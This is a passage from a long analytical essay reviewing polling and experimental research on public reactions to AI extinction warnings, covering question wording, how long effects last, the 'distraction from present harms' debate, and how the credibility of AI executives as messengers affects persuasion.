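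Political strategists have also tested AI messages, but to win support for a party. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on experiments with more than a thousand short videos and finds that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than those on other topics. One example warns that AI will eliminate most jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, calls the work a party messaging document. That description is fair, and the videos' success is evidence of support for Democrats, not for any rule on AI. But the example combines a severe threat with a specific remedy, as research on fear appeals would recommend.

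### Wording and the choices on offer

A poll's wording can affect support as much as a warning does. In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. It had told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral version of the question, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It found that 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it.

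Rethink Priorities suggested that the neutral wording might explain the lower figure, and it probably explains part of it. But one of YouGov's own versions also included a short statement of the case against a pause, and 60 percent of those respondents still supported a pause. The two organizations also recruited people differently, which can easily produce gaps of this size. Rethink Priorities found 70 percent in favor of a federal agency for AI, compared with 55 percent in a Monmouth University poll that used very similar wording three months earlier.

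Although a majority in the poll supported a pause, about 72 percent of respondents said they worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. Just 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war.

By 2026, support for some of the policies that companies were asking for had little room to grow. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute, which favors regulation, asked them to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Between a ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban.

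Measured support for a ban is therefore 21 percent or 63 percent, depending on the alternative. A warning has much more room to move opinion on the choice between standards and a ban. It would be useful to know whether warnings do move it, because an executive who warns of extinction to get a testing law might persuade people that testing isn't enough. Roniger's finding that fear raised support for a pause hints at this.

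### How long the effects last

Nobody seems to have measured how long an extinction warning affects anyone's opinion of regulation. Roniger and Engagious recorded reactions during or soon after the message, and the Harvard audience answered the second survey at the end of the event. A researcher would have to contact the same people again weeks later, which is expensive and requires a very large sample. If an effect fades at a steady rate, its size after *t* weeks is:

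effect after *t* weeks = initial effect × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life, the number of weeks it takes for half the effect to disappear. An effect of 5 points with a half-life of two weeks would fall to 1.25 points after four weeks. That is well inside the 4-point margin of error for groups of 1,000, so a follow-up survey would probably miss it. Distinguishing 1.25 points from zero would take about 12,000 people per group. A report that an effect had "vanished" after a month would therefore usually mean only that the study was too small to detect it.

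Research on another subject suggests that persuasion may have far smaller effects in daily life than in surveys. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks. Their hypothetical votes changed by an estimated 1 percentage point (*d* of about 0.02), which could easily have been chance. The researchers also tested a single open conversation, as in a typical survey study, on other people and found a *d* of 0.36.

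Comparing the two treatments shows how much a survey can increase an argument's effect by making people focus on it. It doesn't show how quickly persuasion fades, because the treatments differed in openness as well as length. Most voters encounter an extinction warning as one headline among many, so even Roniger's modest effects are probably too high for them, although the effects of many such headlines may add up.

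## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

An extinction warning could raise support for regulation and still do harm if it drew attention away from the damage AI is already doing. This worry predates the industry's warnings. In 2022, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might distract from more pressing issues. One of them pointed out that such scenarios are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

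Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, is one of the best-known critics of these warnings. In June 2023 she called the talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was diverting attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. The blogger Doug Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, admires how she contrasts the harm marginalized people suffer now with the potential harm to very powerful people. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), she said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

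In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) thinks present harms become "background noise" when people debate whether a future AI might eliminate humanity. His examples are an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm and a Palestinian whose neighborhood is targeted by automated weapons. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru accuses executives of marketing their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how faulty they are, and of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of that September's warnings suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties.

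These critics describe several possible effects. A reader might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction, an editor might run fewer stories about it, and a legislator or foundation might give it less time or money. Researchers have tested the effect on readers much better than the others.

### What readers worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

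In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers and a third read five about its benefits, while the control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

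Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They realized that this question, which they call "capability", might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it is, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third experiment, they asked all three questions.

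The extinction headlines did make people take extinction more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, compared with no headlines:

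| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

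A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by luck even if the headlines did nothing. They therefore adjusted the p-values upward.

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed significance after the adjustment. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, and the question it concerns, how much the harms matter, is close to what critics have in mind. But the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted p-value in that experiment (0.45) implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect was probably between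 a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

People in every group of the third experiment also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is somewhat surprising because existential harms include human extinction.

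This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people much less concerned about bias or job losses in the short run. But the ratings don't measure how people would choose between extinction and present harms, because someone can give both a 9. A participant might remain just as worried about surveillance and still write her one letter to Congress about extinction. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

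### What newspapers print

An experiment of this kind also doesn't measure whether extinction stories replace stories about present harms before readers see a headline. Suppose a story about biased software raises readers' concern about bias by 0.3 points, and a story about extinction leaves it unchanged. If an editor with room for one AI story runs the extinction story instead of the bias story, her readers end up 0.3 points less concerned about bias than they would have been, even though reading the extinction story didn't lower their concern.

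Warnings can dominate the news for a few days. After several Anthropic employees wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill billions of people, "a tsunami of media attention" followed, according to *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). Over longer periods, extinction seems to have been a minor subject. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to find 16,312 that described negative effects of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of those articles, compared with 50.6 percent for societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent for legal and rights-related risks. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent.

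Coverage mentioned environmental harm much less often, at 1.9 percent, so critics who worry about data centers have more reason to complain about coverage than those who worry about bias. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent compared with 6.8) and environmental risk much less often (0.7 percent compared with 2.4). This might reflect the outlets' politics more than any competition between the two subjects.

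The study's results leave out risks about structure and power, where Whittaker's complaint is strongest. Allaham and colleagues had a category for these risks but dropped it because the language model was bad at recognizing articles about them. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. In a test sample, the model put about 15 percent of the harms into a plainly wrong category.

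The percentages also cover the whole period, so they don't show whether coverage of present harms fell after the warnings of 2023. Even a falling share wouldn't prove that extinction stories had displaced stories about present harms. If a newspaper ran 100 stories on present harms and 5 on extinction one year, then 150 and 50 the next, the share about present harms would fall from 95 to 75 percent while the number of those stories rose by half.

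Researchers may pay less attention than journalists to some present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with academic papers on AI risk and found that tangible social harms were more prominent in the news. Misinformation, for instance, ranked seventh among the risks in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news. This is not the result one would expect if extinction warnings had taken over the press.

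### What lawmakers and funders do

Officials, unlike newspaper readers, have to set priorities, which gives them a reason to put extinction first. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch describes a scenario in which human extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, and an official who believed that figure would rationally spend less time on biased hiring software and would deny that she had been distracted. Whether extinction is a distraction depends partly on how large the risk is, which is why El Louadi spends most of his paper arguing that superintelligence is speculative. His evidence stops in 2025 and relies on models showing little ability to improve AI themselves, so it is now outdated.

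At the end of 2023, after the open letter and the one-sentence statement had made extinction a public issue, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs of distraction. He acknowledged being closer to the people who worry about extinction. Part of his evidence came from Google searches for fourteen subjects, including critics such as Whittaker and Gebru, organizations that study present harms, and topics such as algorithmic bias. He used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected interest in each subject, controlling for general interest in AI.

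For ten of the fourteen, Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, appeared to rise, while interest in copyright and "AI ethics" appeared to fall. He called this weak evidence because the model leaves out other events that could have affected the searches. He also found that several critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This makes sense because journalists who report an extinction warning often ask a critic to respond, and the critic can use the response to talk about present harms. Lennard's article on data centers and weapons was a response to a warning.

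Groups working on present harms also kept receiving funding after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. It gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, though, so some of these decisions probably predated the warnings.

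The best policy evidence against the critics was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement along with more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments could better handle those issues. Grunewald accepted that the summit was some evidence of crowding out.

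Some legislators heard the warnings and still explicitly put present harms first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and wanted policymakers to address more immediate problems, including cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. A Lords committee nevertheless concluded that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

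Later data on American policy give the critics some support. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents mentioned system security, robustness and failures of governance more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. MIT researchers who mapped a wider collection of about 1,000 documents found that the centralization of power and environmental harm were among the least covered risks. Whittaker and Lennard are therefore right that some of the harms they care about most get little coverage in rules written for AI.

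It's much less clear that extinction is the reason. Privacy, one of the present harms that critics say officials ignore, was among the most covered risks in the wider collection. The least covered risks included the welfare of AI systems and the dangers of many AI agents interacting, which are unlikely to be the main concerns of people focused on present harms. The collection also generally excludes laws that apply to AI without being about it, so a labor law that protected O'Sullivan's warehouse worker might not appear. Hung and colleagues warn that their results don't show that any risk lacks adequate regulation, and they don't examine what caused the pattern.

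If officials had neglected present harms to focus on extinction, one would expect strong rules against extinction risks. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores 21 laws, standards and company policies from 0 to 3 on how well they address each of 29 risks. It finds economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed, but the average score across all the risks is only 0.64. The best coverage of dangers from the most advanced models comes from the companies' voluntary policies. The scores are one person's judgments, but they suggest that governments had done little about AI risks of any kind, which the distraction argument doesn't explain.

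### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning of Gebru, the journal Nature and other critics as a formal argument. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
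2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Swoboda and colleagues find both premises largely unsupported. On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but attribute both the funding and the alarm to ChatGPT. On executives, they answer that powerful industries have always dominated debates about their own regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by downplaying risks.

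Swoboda and colleagues' replies about companies and politicians are weaker. To show that companies don't steer discussion toward the future, they mention that Google's chief executive called biased outputs from the company's image generator "unacceptable" in 2024. An apology for one faulty product is weak evidence of what a company tells Congress. Since then, Amodei has published long essays on future dangers, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic risk, so both effects are more plausible now than when the paper was written. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's contributors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter.

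Most of the argument therefore rests on the second premise, which treats attention as a fixed quantity. In fact:

change in attention to present harms = change in total attention to AI − change in attention to extinction

Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then a warning leads it to hold four on extinction. If the total stays at ten, hearings on present harms fall to six, but if alarm about AI raises the total to sixteen, they rise to twelve. Swoboda and colleagues think the second case is closer to what happened, and Grunewald's data are consistent with their view.

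But those data can't rule out distraction, because ChatGPT was also raising interest in AI. Without the warnings, there might still have been sixteen hearings, all about present harms. Testing the second premise properly would require comparing legislatures that were equally interested in AI but had heard different amounts about extinction. Nobody seems to have done this, so the premise lacks evidence, though it could still be true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

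Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think extinction warnings distracted policymakers from present harms. He thought that since Biden's executive order on AI, people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

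Some rules, such as protection for employees who report problems, help with both present harms and extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that other rules compete with each other. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing to stop a model from escaping human control, and a regulator with a small staff might have to choose which problem to work on.

Opponents of regulation can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions shouldn't draw attention away from "proximate" challenges, and Meta later opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialized ones that might be just as dangerous. But he signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms the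 same year.

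## Does it matter who gives the warning and what they gain?

A listener might well accept the complaint about distraction from Whittaker but dismiss it from Clegg, whose company would have had to obey any new rules. People might also discount an extinction warning from Altman because he sells AI, or they might take it more seriously than a professor's because he seems to have something to lose. Psychologists have studied both reactions since the mid-twentieth century, but mostly with speakers whose interests were much clearer than an AI executive's.

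### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether he knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether he is willing to tell it). A Macmillan textbook cites Dennis Haysbert, an actor in commercials for the insurer Allstate. Viewers have no particular reason to think he knows about insurance, and they know that Allstate pays him well. The textbook attributes his success to his seeming likable and straightforward, so a speaker can apparently persuade people without much credibility of either kind.

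An AI executive has expertise, but his company's interests give listeners a reason to distrust him. An academic has less to gain but usually hasn't seen the unreleased models. A former employee like Jacob Coxon has seen them and probably gave up money to leave, so he should seem both expert and trustworthy. The executive's warning should be about as effective as the former employee's if listeners care mostly about expertise, but much weaker if they care mostly about trustworthiness.

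Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran one of the first experiments that attributed the same message to different sources. Some readers, for example, thought an article about atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The articles changed more opinions when readers trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source.

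Later research suggests that this "sleeper effect" occurs mainly when people learn who is speaking after taking in the message. News stories usually put the executive's name or company in the headline, so a distrusted executive probably can't count on readers to forget who gave the warning.

### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could gain credibility by arguing against his own interest. Participants read an argument, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, that courts and prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

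Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked into the reasons in a 1978 experiment about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its methods drastically and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Participants read part of a pro-environment speech by a lawyer running for mayor. Some learned that he had earlier ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmentalists. In other versions, participants learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

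*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports that a lawyer's pro-environment speech was more persuasive when his background or audience made it surprising. The unsurprising speeches were less persuasive for two different reasons. When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which Wood calls a reporting bias. When he had environmentalist ties, they thought he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias.

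This makes it harder to defend company leaders by showing that they mean what they say. Amodei has a long record of worrying about AI, so his warnings, much like the environmentalist lawyer's, are sincere but predictable. An executive who had publicly dismissed the danger and then changed his mind would probably be more persuasive.

Listeners also have a much harder time telling whether an AI company is arguing against its own interest than they did with the criminal in the 1966 experiment, because everyone knows that a criminal would prefer weak courts. Someone who assumes that companies hate regulation will take Altman's request for a licensing agency as a statement against interest, but someone who has heard David Sacks call such requests regulatory capture will take it as self-serving. Sacks's accusation can therefore weaken a warning without containing any evidence about the danger.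 In the odds formula, it raises the listener's estimate of how likely companies are to warn when there is no danger.

Wood lists nine earlier studies, including the one with the criminal, in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and were more persuasive. The effect didn't always appear, and she suspected that participants in some experiments had never formed the expectation the researchers intended. The same could easily happen with AI, since many people have no settled idea of what an AI company wants from the government.

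In a 1968 experiment, Koeske and Crano found that a speaker who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but persuaded them just as much as a speaker they knew nothing about. An executive with an obvious motive might likewise be no less persuasive than an anonymous source.

Wood also proposed a limit to the advantage of surprise. If a speaker's position is very far from the listener's own, the listener may refuse to believe that facts led the speaker to it, and may assume bias whatever the speaker's background. Extinction is an extreme claim, so this could matter a lot for people who find it absurd. It should matter less for the many Americans who already tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity.

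### Unexpected speakers in politics and medicine

Political scientists have since found similar effects in real controversies. Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the false rumor that the American health care reform of 2010 would create "death panels" to decide which elderly patients received care. The most effective correction came from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the reform, and it worked on people regardless of their politics. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) attributed corrections of misinformation about climate change to Republicans, Democrats or scientists. The corrections attributed to Republicans were again the most effective, including with Republican readers.

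A Republican who talks to other Republicans about climate change has the advantages of a surprising message and a shared party. An AI executive has no such bond with most voters, and his warning surprises only those who think regulation would hurt him. These experiments also tested corrections of factual errors, not requests for a new law.

Medicine offers good evidence on what happens when a speaker discloses a financial motive. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied whether a summary named a drug company as the trial's funder, named the National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention funding. Physicians thought a trial was less rigorous and were less willing to prescribe the drug when a company had funded the trial, even if its methods were good.

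A drug company obviously profits from a trial that shows its drug works, so this result is a fairly good guide to how people might treat an AI company's claims about what its models can do. It is a poorer guide to how they might treat the company's warnings, because readers have to work out whether the company gains or loses by giving them.

Admitting a self-interested motive can also help. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found in 2003 that when a company obviously stood to benefit from a good deed, people thought worse of it if it claimed to act only for the public good than if it acknowledged the benefit. By this reasoning, an executive who admits that testing rules might benefit his company could be more credible than one who presents them as a sacrifice. Amodei came close when he listed AI companies among the risks, though he was acknowledging a danger rather than a financial benefit.

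How much the speaker matters also depends on the listener. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave participants a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker, with either two arguments or six. People who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more when they read six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. People who expected to discuss something else were swayed by likability instead. Like this second group, most voters have little need to think hard about the issue, so who gives a warning about AI probably matters more to them than to a legislator who will have to defend her vote.

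Greater credibility doesn't always help, either. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, equally persuasive, or less so, and that the listener's initial opinion mattered. One explanation is that people who already agree with a position think of more arguments of their own when they don't trust the speaker to make the case. Since most Americans already favor rules for AI, a distrusted advocate may hurt the cause less than their reputation suggests.

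### A scientist and a journalist on AI's energy use

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied both the message and the source it cited. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and two others read that its electricity consumption could rival that of entire countries. Within each pair, one text cited scientific research and the other cited a news article, but the figures were identical. A fifth group read nothing.

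The message affected people's views much more than the messenger did. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text worsened people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 30 points in the news version and 28 in the scientist's version. The messenger made a detectable difference to only one of the 14 outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled refrigerator (p = 0.036). If the outcomes were independent, at least one such result would turn up by chance about half the time.

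The experiment is less conclusive about regulation. The two negative texts together raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The scientist's version raised it by 7.6 points, which implies that the news version raised it by about 3. The published p-values suggest a margin of error of roughly 6 points on the difference between the two, so the scientist's version may have been more than twice as persuasive as the news version or no more persuasive.

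The contrast between the messengers was also weak. The news version was still a report of research, so readers may have trusted the same unnamed scientists in both cases. More importantly, a scientist and a journalist differ mainly in expertise, and readers had no reason to suspect either of profiting from what they said. To test the effect of self-interest, the researchers would have needed a source with a financial stake, such as a company that sells AI for buildings and gains if people believe the positive text, or a chipmaker that admits how much power its products use.

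Brodeur and colleagues note that their result matches a 2019 study of home heating by Hafner and colleagues, who compared four types of messenger that differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger did not affect what households chose, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect. This is better evidence that trustworthiness can be unimportant, but few people suspect a hidden agenda behind advice on heating.

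### Why people rejected the extinction statement

If many people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement because they distrusted company leaders, some should have said so when researchers asked them to explain. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans online and classified the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed with the statement. The main objections were that other priorities were more important, that AI wouldn't cause extinction (23.4 percent of those who disagreed) and that it wasn't a threat yet (21.6 percent). Smaller groups wrote that people would keep AI under control (8.8 percent), that it had benefits (8.8 percent), that it wasn't capable of such harm (5 percent) or that the idea was science fiction (2.9 percent).

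Rethink Priorities does not list suspicion of the signers' motives among the themes in people's explanations, which is modest evidence that few people rejected the statement because of who had signed it. But the researchers asked people to explain their response to a sentence that doesn't mention its signers, and they warned that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. The survey also dates from 2023, before the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of fearmongering.

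Some supporters of AI safety also worry that because most of the people giving the warnings are white men in technology, other people may not listen. Rethink Priorities' surveys give little support to this worry, since women favored regulation and a pause more than men did. Women might still respond better to a female speaker, but only an experiment could show that.

Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives in the 2026 focus groups, which gives more reason to think that the speakers are a problem, at least among conservatives. But Engagious didn't test the same warning from anyone else, so it's unclear whether conservatives distrusted these three men or simply found catastrophe implausible. Participants also disbelieved many claims in an opposing script that promised rapid progress in health, food production and the economy. They seem to have doubted large claims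 about AI in general, whether or not the claims were flattering to the industry.

### Whom people say they trust

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69 percent of 2,000 American adults named international bodies, or AI researchers at universities or nonprofits, among their most trusted sources on AI safety. AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower. The institute campaigns against the companies' present course. The 69 percent also combines several kinds of source, so the share who trust any one of them may be lower.

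Bryson Gillette's poll slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that one person in five wouldn't trust anyone, rising to 30 percent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. So some of the most worried people may be hard for any messenger to reach, although they may also need the least persuading.

Bryson Gillette also sorted people by how accurately they could identify what AI can already do. The 15 percent with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, so an executive's warning may be most persuasive to people who know little about AI. But this group was also less likely to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (48 percent, compared with 79 percent of those with high scores).

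A Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026 also found scientists more trusted. According to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 percent had "a lot" or "some" trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. For the chief executives of AI companies, the network published only the shares who trusted them a lot (13 percent) and not at all (34 percent). The other 53 percent were somewhere in between or undecided, so it isn't clear how far the chief executives trail the scientists.

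When the pollsters asked people whose judgment on AI regulation they would trust more, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose an AI chief executive, and 40 percent weren't sure. Among the 18 percent who use AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the executive and 34 percent chose their member of Congress. Anthropic and other AI companies sponsor the Washington AI Network's annual gala, but there is no obvious sign that this affected the questions.

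However, describing a danger and deciding policy are different roles. Someone might believe what Amodei says about his company's models and still want officials to make the decisions, which is roughly what he asks for. People who rate executives poorly as decision-makers could even strongly support regulating them.

The label "scientist" also covers both the people developing AI and academics who are independent of the companies. *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, an article on ScienceBlog, reports that Americans are concerned about whether the scientists developing AI can manage its risks responsibly. Independent academics may escape this suspicion, but only if the audience can tell them apart from those developers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) finds that AI itself is not a polarized issue, but that Democrats and Republicans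 differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A scientist's warning could therefore create a partisan divide over AI that doesn't otherwise exist.

Climate campaigners have dealt with this partly by recruiting speakers from outside science. The British charity Climate Outreach studies which messengers different groups trust and trains them. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist who has worked on climate for more than ten years reports finding no organization that trains doctors, clergy or other trusted non-experts to talk about AI. The specialist searched informally and asks readers to point out anything the search missed.

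### The missing experiment

A direct test would give all participants the same extinction warning and change only the speaker. Nobody seems to have published a randomized study that compares an AI company's chief executive, an independent scientist and a former employee in this way, or one that tells some readers what a company might gain from its warning.

Polls can't replace such a study, because people who say they trust scientists more may still react to a scientist's warning much as they would to an executive's. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen, at least when neither speaker has anything to gain. The older experiments show that self-interest matters when everybody agrees on what the interest is, but they can't establish which interest voters attribute to an AI executive. Observing a single speaker with a motive doesn't help much either. Soares had a book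 to sell when he spoke at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that his audience still became more worried, but nobody else gave the same talk for comparison.

A design from research on chatbot persuasion would suit this question. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In one study, some participants received no warning beforehand, some received a general warning, and others received the general warning plus information about the chatbot's specific motives. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of knowing a motive from the effect of being on guard.

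For extinction warnings, the researchers could vary what people are told about the company's motive. One group would learn that a warning might win the company favorable rules, another that it might drive customers away, and a third would learn neither. If people reason as the odds formula suggests, the first group should find the danger least believable and the second group most believable. The researchers could also ask everyone what they thought the speaker wanted, to check whether the information had changed their view of his motive.

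Such a study would have to be large, because the difference between two speakers is likely to be smaller than the difference between a warning and no warning. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, researchers need approximately:

people per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / difference²

Here *p* is the average share of people who support the rule. Suppose support for mandatory testing is 60 percent with no warning, 65 percent after a scientist's warning and 63 percent after an executive's. Detecting the scientist's 5-point effect would take about 1,500 people per group, but detecting the 2-point gap between the speakers would take about 9,200. With three speakers and a comparison group, that comes to almost 37,000 people, more than three times as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all their experiments on distraction. A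 smaller study could still measure belief in the danger and trust in the speaker, because the choice of speaker probably affects these more than it affects support for a popular rule.

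## Does distrust of AI companies weaken demand for regulation?

Distrust of AI companies goes well beyond a few famous executives. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms in autumn 2026, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Three in five weren't fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). In the United States, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people about nine prominent technology leaders, Euronews (2026) reports. The respondents were aged 18 to 34, and for each leader, at least 65 percent said they didn't trust that person to act responsibly on AI, according to TechSpot.

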